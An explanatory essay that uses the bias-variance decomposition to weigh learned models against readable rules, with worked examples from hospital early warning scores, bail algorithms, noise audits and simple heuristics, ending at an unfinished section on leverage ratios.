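# Using the bias-variance decomposition to decide how closely to oversee a learned model compared with a simple rule

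## Expected error, and the choice between a learned model and a simple rule

In statistics, the bias-variance decomposition splits a predictor's average error into three parts: noise, which no predictor using the same inputs could remove; bias, the gap between the average prediction and the right answer; and variance, the scatter of the predictions around their own average. Statisticians use it to decide how complex a model their data can support. People who approve automated systems for serious uses face a similar choice between allowing a model fitted to data and insisting on a rule short enough for a person to read. They also have to decide how closely to check whichever they allow. It is not obvious that the decomposition can settle these questions, and it is less obvious when a system can influence the data or the process that trains it.

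Hospitals make this choice on ordinary wards, where some patients suddenly get worse and staff want as much warning as possible. One tool is the National Early Warning Score, whose current version, NEWS2, is the standard across NHS England. The chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives 0 to 3 points for each of a few bedside measurements, and a nurse adds them up. A patient who is alert (0 points) and breathing ordinary air (0), with 22 breaths a minute (2), an oxygen saturation of 94% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1), scores 7. The College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical care skills when the total is 7 or more. NEWS2 is a simple rule, meaning a decision procedure that a person can read, check and apply in full.

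The alternative is a learned model, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data and not from written instructions. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes one fitted to 901,491 hospital admissions. It uses 97 items from the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death or transfer to intensive care. The score comes from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, which is too much calculation for a nurse to do on paper.

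The overseer is whoever decides whether a system may be used and under what conditions, such as a regulator, the hospital itself or a developer's safety team. The overseer must decide which of the two scores to allow and how much scrutiny to apply. Scrutiny here means the effort that goes into testing, audit, monitoring, human review and limits on use.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of six scores on the records of 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. eCARTv5 ranked a patient who deteriorated within a day above one who did not about 90% of the time, and the original NEWS did so about 83% of the time. With the alarm thresholds matched for sensitivity, eCARTv5 flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations. But NEWS, which needs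 no computer, did better than the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the AI scores. These results call for some caution because the study's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCARTv5, and because earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt had put the Epic index ahead of NEWS.

Scrutiny is less consistent. A data brief from ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored them after deployment, though ASTP found that fewer did so for all or most of their models. When Edelson and colleagues wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared two general early warning scores, neither of which was the Epic index.

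This kind of head-to-head comparison is evidence about particular products in particular hospitals. The decomposition is useful because, before anyone runs the comparison, it gives a reason to expect one sort of predictor to do better than another.

### Deriving the decomposition

Let x stand for everything on record about a patient and y for the outcome that the hospital wants to predict. A training set D contains N past cases for which the hospital knows both x and y. A fitting procedure turns D into a predictor, and f(x; D) is its prediction for a patient with record x. The notation includes D because another N cases from the same wards would have produced a slightly different predictor, and so a different prediction for the same patient. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992), which introduced the decomposition to machine learning, derives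 it in two steps.

Start with a single training set and a new patient. Patients with identical records do not all have the same outcome, so let g(x) be the average outcome among them. The error y − f(x; D) is the sum of y − g(x) and g(x) − f(x; D). Squaring that sum and averaging over the possible outcomes, with E for "average", gives

E[(y − f(x; D))²] = E[(y − g(x))²] + (g(x) − f(x; D))² + 2(g(x) − f(x; D)) · E[y − g(x)]

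The last term, the cross term, is zero. For a given patient and training set, g(x) − f(x; D) is a fixed number, and it multiplies the average of y − g(x), which is zero because g(x) is defined as the average of y. The remaining terms are the noise, E[(y − g(x))²], which does not depend on the predictor, and the squared distance between the prediction and g(x).

This squared distance depends on which cases happened to end up in D. So the next step is to average it over all the training sets of N cases that the same source could have yielded. Let m(x) be the average prediction over those training sets. Then f(x; D) − g(x) is the sum of f(x; D) − m(x) and m(x) − g(x), and with E now averaging over training sets,

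E[(f(x; D) − g(x))²] = E[(f(x; D) − m(x))²] + (m(x) − g(x))² + 2(m(x) − g(x)) · E[f(x; D) − m(x)]

Here too the cross term is zero, because m(x) is the average of f(x; D) and the deviations above and below an average cancel. Putting the steps together:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The bias is m(x) − g(x), and the variance is E[(f(x; D) − m(x))²]. Averaging each term over the patients in a ward gives its value for the whole ward.

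The derivation assumes that error means squared error, because the losses usually used in classification don't split additively in the same clean way, as Neal (2019) notes in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*. It also assumes that the training cases and the new patient come from one fixed source. If the source changed, the algebra would still hold with g(x) redefined for the new patients, but there would no longer be any reason to expect predictions fitted to the old patients to centre on g(x). Finally, the new patient's outcome must be independent of the training set D once x is given. This can fail on a ward where nurses see the score and act on it, because the outcome then depends on the prediction and, through it, on D. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that showing clinicians the Epic index and one other score may have affected the outcomes in their study.

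The decomposition averages error over hypothetical training sets, but a hospital buys one model, fitted once. Testing that model on new patients measures its total error, but even a very large test does not show how different the model would have been with other training data. Finding that out requires someone who can refit the model.

### Other meanings of "bias" and "noise"

In everyday talk about AI, bias usually means discrimination, or unfair treatment of a group. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, point out that the word also covers any predictable error in one direction, which is close to the statistical sense. A system can have either fault without the other. A forecast that overestimates every hospital stay by three days has a bias of three days but treats all groups alike. Suppose instead that doctors had sent one group of patients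 to intensive care less readily than others who were just as ill. A model trained on those transfers could match g(x) exactly, and so have no statistical bias, yet still reproduce the unequal treatment. Fairness therefore needs its own tests. For this reason, Churpek and colleagues compared the accuracy of eCARTv5 across age, sex and race, and the hospital survey reported checks for bias (74% of hospitals) separately from checks for accuracy.

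Kahneman uses "noise" in another sense. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, he told Nesterak that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is the variability among people who judge the same case. Statisticians would call this variance over judges. Insurance underwriters' quotes, for example, differed by about 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Kahneman said that a checklist such as the Apgar score for newborns removes nearly all of this noise. A learned model that always returns the same score for the same record does too, but it may still have a large variance over training sets. A claim that a system has low variance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to judges, training sets or something else.

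### A worked comparison

Squared error needs a numerical outcome, so this example uses another forecast that wards make, which is how many more days a patient will need the bed. The figures are invented. For one kind of patient, the remaining stay has a variance of 4 around its average, or a standard deviation of two days. That variance is the noise for any predictor. The hospital can use its 1,000 past cases to adjust the cut-offs of a short rule or to fit a learned model.

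| Predictor, 1,000 training cases | Noise | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 4 | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Learned model | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 | 10.25 |

The learned model has twelve times the variance of the rule but is still the better choice, because the rule is wrong by three days in the same direction whatever data the hospital uses to tune it.

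Suppose next that variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases, as it is exactly for a simple average and roughly for many models of fixed form. With N cases, the rule's expected error is 13 + 500/N and the learned model's is 4.25 + 6,000/N. The two are equal when 8.75 = 5,500/N, or N is about 630. Below that, the rule has the lower expected error. With 250 cases, the totals are 15 for the rule and 28.25 for the learned model, so a small hospital fitting its own model could do far worse than one using a checklist. As the number of cases grows, the totals approach 13 for the rule and 4.25 for the learned model. Churpek and colleagues warn that machine-learning models can perform poorly when the training data are too few or unrepresentative, which is partly a warning about this variance term.

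Noise is the same in both rows only because x means the whole record, including the parts the rule doesn't use. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. In this decomposition, the error from leaving them out counts as bias. The same paper traces NEWS2 to expert opinion and clinical experience. A rule written that way, without a training set, has no variance over training sets. Geman and colleagues treat such a fixed rule as the extreme case, with no variance but likely substantial bias because it doesn't depend on the data.

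### The U-shaped curve

With 250 cases, the hospital could take a weighted average of the two forecasts instead of using the learned model alone. If both err in the same direction and their scatter is uncorrelated, the expected errors are as follows.

| Weight on learned model | Bias² | Variance, 250 cases | Expected error, 250 cases | Variance, 1,000 cases | Expected error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
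| 0 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 2.24 | 12.49 | 0.56 | 10.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.56 | 12.56 | 1.14 | 9.14 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 15.21 | 2.24 | 8.49 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15.44 | 20.44 | 3.86 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 28.25 | 6 | 10.25 |

As the weight on the learned model rises, bias falls and variance grows, and total error follows the classical U-shaped curve. Error is lowest at a weight of about 0.3 with 250 cases and a little over 0.6 with 1,000. At both sample sizes, some mixture has lower error than either the rule or the model alone, so choosing between them seems slightly artificial if only error matters. The choice is less artificial for an overseer, because any weight above zero means giving up the readable rule.

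The weight is a crude measure of flexibility, the range of patterns a model can fit. Other methods control flexibility with their own settings. In nearest-neighbour prediction, which averages the outcomes of the k past cases most similar to the new one, the setting is k. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) explains that, for a case in the training set, using one neighbour gives no bias and a variance equal to the noise, while using k neighbours divides that variance by k but generally adds some bias. With noise of 4, averaging four neighbours cuts the variance to 1 and averaging sixteen cuts it to 0.25, but some of the sixteen may not be very similar to the case, which can add bias.

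Geman and colleagues measured both bias and variance, which was possible because they had invented the problem and could draw as many training sets as they liked. The task was to tell whether a point in a rectangle lay above or below a wavy line. They drew 100 training sets of 100 points, fitted a nearest-neighbour predictor to each, and compared the predictions. Bias rose and variance fell as the number of neighbours increased from one to ten. When a point's position fully determined its class, two or three neighbours gave the lowest error. When they blurred the boundary by shifting each point at random before assigning its class, eight or nine did best. Small neural networks showed the same pattern. Fifteen hidden units, the internal elements that give a network its flexibility, were best for the clean problem, and one was best for the blurred problem. Noise adds a constant to every predictor's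 error, but it also raises the variance of a flexible model, which partly fits the noise in its training data. The right amount of flexibility therefore depends on how predictable the outcome is as well as on the number of cases.

Their results on handwritten digits were less clear-cut, because variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and early stopping, and still concluded that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." Neal traces the idea back to a 1952 paper by Grenander, who spoke of an "uncertainty principle", and to a 1990 textbook by Hastie and Tibshirani. The 1992 paper made it widely known in machine learning, and textbooks turned it into advice to add flexibility only as long as bias falls faster than variance grows. The algebra does not prove that the two must trade off, and both Neal and *Reconciling modern machine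 learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) report large models that depart from the U shape.

A statistician can follow the advice without knowing the bias or the variance, usually by cross-validation. The statistician leaves out one case, fits the model to the others, predicts the missing case and records the squared error, then repeats this for every case and averages the errors. Doing this at each level of flexibility shows which level has the lowest average error. Churpek and colleagues tuned eCARTv5 with a version of cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the data at a time and scoring the model on how well it ranked patients.

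A simple rule can have low bias. Geman and colleagues argued that a restriction on a model is harmless if the patterns it still allows include the true one, or something near it. They tested this on the digits by changing how nearest-neighbour prediction compares images. Instead of counting the pixels on which two images differ, they measured how far one must be deformed to match the other, and prediction improved significantly. In the bed forecast, if the clinicians knew enough to write a rule with a bias of 0.5 instead of 3, with the same variance, the rule would have lower expected error than the learned model at every sample size.

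The paper also covers lending, where the choice is similar to the hospital's. The conventional method, a logit model, assumes a linear relation between an applicant's details and the log-odds of repayment, and it will be too biased if that assumption is far off. Lenders had about 20 variables per applicant, records of many thousands of repaid and defaulted loans, and no well-founded theory of who defaults. Geman and colleagues thought this circumstance, which they called "rather uncommon", favoured a more flexible method such as a neural network. By the same reasoning, a lender with only a few hundred loans on file would have grounds to keep the logit model even while suspecting that it was wrong.

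## The argument from sources of error to amounts of scrutiny

The U-shaped curve helps a statistician decide how flexible to make a model, but an overseer needs a reason to spend more effort checking one system than another. Deriving that reason from the curve requires assumptions that are not part of the algebra. The full argument is as follows.

1. What the overseer wants to reduce is average error.
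2. Making a system more flexible lowers its bias and raises its variance.
3. The overseer can measure both.
4. What testing finds also holds in use, and the system's errors are mistakes, not the pursuit of another aim.
5. The data and the right answers do not depend on the system.
6. Each component of error responds to a known form of scrutiny.

Therefore the overseer should measure the components of the error, allow the level of flexibility with the lowest total error, and spend each further hour of checking where it removes the most error.

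No one seems to have published the argument in this form. It combines textbook statistics with proposals from fairness research, the psychology of judgement and legal theory. The nearest thing to a single source is *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018), which tries to explain why a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to choose between systems based on a test. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to apply the test result to a system in use. They rule out a change in the kind of patient a ward admits, a model whose output ends up in its successor's training data, and a system with aims of its own, which is the starting point for economists' models of delegation. Premise 6 is needed to get from the diagnosis to a plan for allocating effort. It could be false even if the other five were true, because an overseer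 might know exactly how much of a system's error was bias and still not know what to do about it.

### Matching checks to components

Spelled out, premise 6 makes these claims:

| Component | What shows it | Needs right answers? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance over repeated runs | Running the same case again | No | Averaging the runs |
| Variance over training sets | Refitting on other data | No | More data, averaging, less flexibility |
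| Bias | Comparison with trusted answers | Yes | A more flexible model or a better rule |
| Noise | Different outcomes for identical records | Yes | New inputs; otherwise the overseer accepts the risk |

Few people have enough fresh data to refit a model many times, so they usually use the bootstrap, which draws new training sets at random from the existing one. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it to fit 100 versions of a logistic regression, a fairly rigid kind of model, to COMPAS, a much-studied set of records on re-offending. All 100 versions made the same prediction for one person in the test set, but they split evenly over another. A court using only one version would not have noticed that the second person's prediction depended on which training set was drawn.

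Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two versions picked at random agree about a case. If B₀ of the B versions predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes",

self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

This measure is 1 when all the versions agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With 101 versions, a value below 0.7 means that at least 19 dissent from the majority. Cooper and colleagues fitted 101 random forests, a more flexible method, to the same records. About half of the people in the test set scored below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter the versions split almost evenly. The formula doesn't use recorded outcomes, which is an advantage where the records may reflect discrimination, but it also means that the models can all agree and still be wrong.

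Averaging reduces this variance. In the bed forecast, the average of five independently trained models has a fifth of the variance of one, which cuts the variance from 6 to 1.2 and the total from 10.25 to 5.45. The bias stays the same because averaging does not change the expected prediction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) checked the same arithmetic for variance over repeated runs. They drew 320 answers to each of a set of hard science questions from OpenAI's language model o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for a model that takes actions, because it is usually impossible to undo an action and try again.

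The total of 5.45 assumes that the five models' errors are unrelated, which requires five separate sets of 1,000 cases. A hospital with 5,000 cases could get the same total by fitting one model to all of them. If it has only 1,000 cases and trains five models on resamples of those, the models will share much of their error. Suppose each still has a variance of 6 and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average is then 6 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 3.6, and the total is 7.85. That is still a decent gain without new data, but when the decisions are yes-or-no, a majority vote can increase the error on cases that most versions get wrong. Cooper and colleagues' method averages resampled models and gives no decision where they disagree too much, so someone else has to decide those arbitrary cases.

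Running a model again takes less computation than refitting it, and an outsider can do it, but the results can be falsely reassuring. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each combination of model and prompt five times on a set of project-management questions. Overall scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between runs, and the paper warns against mistaking low variability for correctness. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), re-running an audit for demographic bias changed 0.52% of 1.19 million matched answers. But for the models most affected by re-running, swapping the order of the answer options flipped between 38% and 73% of answers. Someone who always lists the options in one order would see that effect as a bias, and no number of re-runs would expose it. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) describes a better design for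 testing ethical decisions, which takes 30 samples of each of several logically equivalent wordings to separate the variation within one wording from the differences between wordings.

Bias is harder to find because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. The right answer for the bed forecast is known once the patient goes home, but no later event reveals the right prison sentence. Chen and colleagues note that even with recorded outcomes, bias and noise are difficult to estimate separately when the records are detailed, since hardly any two cases are alike. They also point out a partial solution, which is to compare two predictors that are given the same record. The noise is the same for both, so it cancels in the comparison.

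In the bed forecast, testing gives total errors of 13.5 for the rule and 10.25 for the learned model, and refitting gives variances of 0.5 and 6. Subtracting the variances leaves 13 and 4.25, which are each squared bias plus noise. The noise is the same for both, so the rule has 8.75 more squared bias than the model. We can't tell whether the model's 4.25 is all noise or, for example, a noise of 1 and a bias of 1.8 days. That matters for deciding whether the better system is worth improving, but not for choosing between the two.

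If most of the 4.25 is noise, further testing, retraining and averaging won't reduce that part, and only a new input can. Suppose a quarter of the unexplained variation in length of stay comes from whether the patient has someone at home. Recording this would lower the noise from 4 to 3 for any predictor that used it well. Chen and colleagues suggest looking for missing variables among clusters of people whose error rates differ most between groups. They also prove that if outcomes are noisier in one group than in another, no model can make the average errors equal without new information or a deliberate loss of accuracy. If nobody can find a useful new input, the overseer can only accept the risk or choose not to automate the decision.

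### Where a unit of effort removes most error

Suppose a hospital group uses the rule at one site and the learned model at another, with equal numbers of similar patients. Staff audit the rule by comparing its forecasts with actual stays, find that it is off by three days for these patients, and adjust it. The rule treats these patients the same as some others for whom its error is smaller, so the adjustment is a compromise that only halves the bias. Because the total error includes the square of the bias, which falls from 9 to 2.25, the rule's total falls from 13.5 to 6.75.

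The audit therefore removes 6.75 units of error, while averaging five models at the other site removes 4.8. If the two jobs take the same resources, the group should audit the rule, even though it is the readable system with the lower variance. The averaged model, with an error of 5.45, would still forecast better than the corrected rule, and the group might do best to use it at both sites. While both systems are in use, though, flexibility is a poor guide to which of them needs attention.

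The gains from averaging also shrink quickly. A second model removes 3 units of error, a third removes 1, a fourth 0.5 and a fifth 0.3. If the audit costs as much as training four extra models, it removes about 1.7 units for the cost of each model. The group should then train a second model, audit the rule, and only then consider a third model. The group could also spend the money on more data. Chen and colleagues estimate the value of more data by training on samples of different sizes and fitting a curve to the errors. In the bed forecast, another 1,000 cases would remove 3 units.

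Many overseers would still want to watch the learned model more closely, and they may have good reason to, since its rare errors could be worse or harder to foresee. This concern is an objection to treating average error as the thing to reduce, and the arithmetic does not account for it.

### The noise audit

An organisation can also measure noise in Kahneman's sense, the variation among people's judgements, without knowing the right answers. As he told Nesterak, "If the judgements are variable, then the errors are variable." He and his co-authors call the method a noise audit. It suits groups whose members ought to be interchangeable, such as emergency doctors or insurance underwriters. Managers give everyone the same realistic case, ask each person separately for a precise answer, such as a sum of money, and look at how much the answers vary.

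An investment firm that tried this found that any two of its analysts' valuations of the same company differed by 44% on average, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. Its leaders, like the executives who underestimated the spread of underwriters' quotes, had no idea the figure would be so large. Separate answers are essential because, as Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly, people in an ordinary meeting drift towards whatever the boss says first, which hides the variation without improving anyone's judgement.

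*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review* of Kahneman's book, describes three kinds of variation that an audit can detect. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), some are harsher only on certain crimes (stable pattern noise), and the same judge may differ from day to day with mood or weather (occasion noise). Learned models have rough counterparts to all three. Running a model again tests for occasion noise, and refitting it tests for the other two.

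Like the Apgar checklist, a fixed risk score that a court applies to everyone removes this variation between judges and between days. This is presumably what Sunstein means in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) by "algorithms eliminate noise". The *Michigan Law Review* piece objects that a model can learn the noise in its training data, and that its consistency may then come with more statistical bias. Both descriptions can be true of the same model. Two people with the same record get the same score, which is a gain in equal treatment. But the gap between this model's prediction and the average prediction, f(x; D) − m(x), is also the same every time that record comes up, so someone who has only the one model can't distinguish it from bias.

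### Rules, standards and overfitted precedents

Lawyers have argued about a similar choice for much longer. A rule fixes the content of the law in advance, for example by forbidding anyone to drive above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was excessive. Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* compared the two largely by the effort they require. Rules take more effort to write and standards take more effort to apply, so rules are better suited to situations that come up often. Scrutiny is similar, since one audit of a written rule serves every later case, while human review has to be repeated for each one.

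Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, argue that the much finer rules lawmakers could write using large data sets would work only while the future resembles the past. Machine learning had seemed likely to favour rules over standards because it would make such rules possible. But where overfitting or omitted variables are likely, Fagan and Levmore would trust both AI and rules less and rely more on standards, which leave more to human judgement. A statistician would instead respond to overfitting with a simpler model.

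The decomposition supports them on omitted variables, since a judge may be able to see a relevant fact that no rule or model has as an input. It supports them less on overfitting, which is a problem of variance, because noise audits suggest that handing cases to individual people also adds a good deal of variance. Ayres and Listokin (2026), in *Legal Overfitting*, argue that judges can overfit too. A judge trying to reconcile earlier decisions, some of them partly arbitrary, may give weight to facts that did not influence the outcomes. They recommend the machine learning practice of working out a theory from some of the cases and testing it on the rest, and they illustrate the problem with a decision tree for the fair use defence in copyright law.

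Fagan and Levmore also expect a person and an AI system together to outperform the AI system alone in some circumstances. Bail hearings have provided a large test of a similar claim.

### What happens when judges overrule a bail algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. Each file came with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

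Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because a strict judge will see less misconduct just by releasing fewer people, and because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done. Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first difficulty by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For the second, they relied on the fact that the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have detained, and the conduct of those people can be used to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

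The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events, which Kahneman would call occasion noise. After they dealt with someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to NBER's *Algorithms,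 Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

This is awkward for premise 6, because human review does not act on any one component of error. The extra facts are a new input, and a judge who weighs them well reduces what the algorithm had to treat as noise, while one who weighs them badly adds scatter between judges and between days. Courts, hospitals and employers often leave the final decision to a person, sometimes because the law requires it, and they cannot know which effect this has unless they check.

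The results may not apply to every reviewer. The bail algorithm was a points score that a person could work out by hand, more like NEWS2 than eCARTv5, and people might be better at catching the odder mistakes of a flexible model. The judges also usually decided from the file, before hearings that lasted less than five minutes, whereas a doctor who has examined the patient has more information.

A reviewer's opinion is also not independent of the system's. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If reviewers lean towards the system's answer, their errors will be correlated with its errors, and review will remove less error than two separate opinions would. For the same reason, five models trained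 on the same 1,000 cases reduce error less than five trained on different ones.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will be right everywhere, because the effect depends on the reviewers' skill. An overseer could record reviewers' overrides, compare them with outcomes, and let only those who improve on the algorithm override it. In the city they studied, about six judges would have qualified. Identifying them takes a lot of data, though. The average judge made roughly 110 overrides in three and a half years, and a small court or a single hospital ward might never collect enough data to tell a skilled reviewer from a lucky one.

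## When simple rules have predicted better than complex models

According to Premise 2, flexibility lowers bias and raises variance. If so, a rule that leaves out useful information should sometimes predict better than a model that includes it, mainly where data are scarce. Psychologists and central bankers have reported such cases. But variance does not explain all of them, and in the most famous case the rule may have predicted well partly because most regulators were not yet enforcing it.

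### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a procedure for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses yes-or-no cues, for instance whether a city has a football team in the top league. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) break it into three steps: go through the cues in order of validity, stop at the first one on which the two cities differ, and pick the city with the "yes". A cue's validity is the share of its answers that are correct.

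Suppose a ward wants to predict which of two patients will stay longer. Its records contain 50 pairs in which only one patient lived alone, and that patient stayed longer in 40 of them, so this cue has a validity of 0.8. Being over 80 has a validity of 0.7, and arriving by ambulance 0.6. If both new patients live alone, the first cue can't separate them, so the ward looks at age next. If only one is over 80, the ward predicts that this patient will stay longer, even if the other came by ambulance.

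In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, averaged over the 20 sets. It also looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used 7.7. Even tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option without weighting them, was more accurate than regression on new cases. Before hearing the result, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

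Regression is fairly rigid, so a comparison with more flexible methods is a harder test. In 2003 Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that rely on similar past cases, and the decision-tree program C4.5 on the city problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them when up to 40% of the cities were available for training, and did worse when more were available. But they scored each method on all the cities, including the ones it was trained on, which favours methods that memorise. Brighton repeated the work in 2006, testing only on unseen cities, and take-the-best predicted better than the other methods at every sample size. He usually found the same pattern across 20 data sets.

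Gigerenzer's group invented take-the-best and produced much of this evidence. The city problem also has only yes-or-no cues, so it gives a flexible model less detail to learn from than a hospital record would.

### Where the advantage comes from

Take-the-best's advantage has to come from lower variance rather than lower bias, because, as Gigerenzer and Brighton point out, practically all the rival methods can reproduce any pattern of answers it can give. They attribute the lower variance to take-the-best ignoring how the cues depend on one another.

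One test changed a single step of the rule. After choosing the first cue, a "greedy" version recalculates the validity of the remaining cues using only the pairs that the first cue left undecided, and it repeats this after each further cue. With this change, accuracy on the city problem fell to about the level of the machine-learning methods.

Each new estimate is less reliable because it is based on fewer pairs. If two cues have true validities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the ward estimates each from 200 independent pairs, it will put them in the wrong order less than 2% of the time. With 20 pairs each, it will do so about a quarter of the time. Different training samples then produce different cue orders and so different forecasts, which is variance over training sets.

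Gigerenzer and Brighton also built two artificial environments where they knew the true answer and so could measure bias and variance directly. Take-the-best predicted best in one of them. In the other, the cues were uncorrelated and each mattered more than all the later ones combined. Take-the-best had no bias in that environment, but the greedy version predicted better because it had lower variance.

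This complicates premise 2. The two versions can produce the same set of cue orders, so they are equally flexible, but their variances differed. The version that did less calculation did not always have the lower variance, so an overseer can't infer a rule's variance from its length.

Einhorn and Hogarth found in 1975 that tallying tended to beat regression under three rough conditions: the cues explained no more than about half the variation in the outcome, the cues overlapped, and there were ten or fewer cases per cue. eCARTv5, the hospital model with 97 inputs, had more than 9,000 admissions per input.

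### Checklists made by rounding a regression

Take-the-best compares pairs, but courts and hospitals usually need a score for one person. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for making one, called select-regress-and-round. The analyst first selects a few inputs by adding them one at a time, each time taking the one that improves the fit most, and then fits a logistic regression to those inputs alone. Finally, the analyst rescales the weights so that the largest has a chosen size, such as 3, and rounds them all to whole numbers. For example, weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3 become 3, 1.75 and −0.75 after rescaling, and 3, 2 and −1 after rounding.

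Their main example is bail. They used experience to select only two factors, the defendant's age and number of past failures to appear in court, and allowed up to 10 points for each.

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

One version of the rule releases anyone who scores below 10.5. A 24-year-old who has missed court once scores 12 and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record scores 8 and goes free. A reader can also see that the rule releases everyone over 50, however often they have missed court, because they can't score more than 10. Someone who finds that unacceptable can object before the rule is used. Finding a similar quirk in a large model would take a good deal of testing.

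Using 165,000 nonviolent cases from one large city, Jung and colleagues compared the checklist with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that used 64 inputs. The two performed almost identically at every release rate. Jung and colleagues estimated that with the 10.5 threshold, judges could release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share missing court would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The estimates typically moved by about half a percentage point when the researchers allowed for a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court.

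The forest had plenty of data to learn from, about 38,000 released defendants, so its tie with the checklist suggests that the other 62 inputs added very little. Unlike take-the-best, which won through low variance, the checklist did well because it had little bias to begin with. Geman and colleagues described this case when they called a restriction harmless if it still allows the true pattern.

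On 22 public data sets, the simple rules, which used at most five inputs with weights between −3 and 3, did slightly worse than random forests. The rules had an average AUC (the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 87%, about the same as a logistic regression using every input, while random forests averaged 92%. Jung and colleagues chose only tasks that a person could plausibly learn, such as judging whether cells are malignant. They left out image recognition, where rules this simple would have been unlikely to do well.

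They also give a mathematical reason why the loss is often small. Treat the simple score as the full model's score plus random noise, and let γ be the variance of that noise divided by the variance of the full score within each class. If everything is normally distributed, then

AUC of simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of full score) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Jung and colleagues call the two scores comparable when γ is about 1 or less. At γ = 1, however, an AUC of 90% falls to 82%. That is roughly the gap between eCARTv5 and the original NEWS in the Yale New Haven study, so a loss that looks small on this scale can mean tens of thousands of extra alarms.

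### Leverage ratios and the financial crisis

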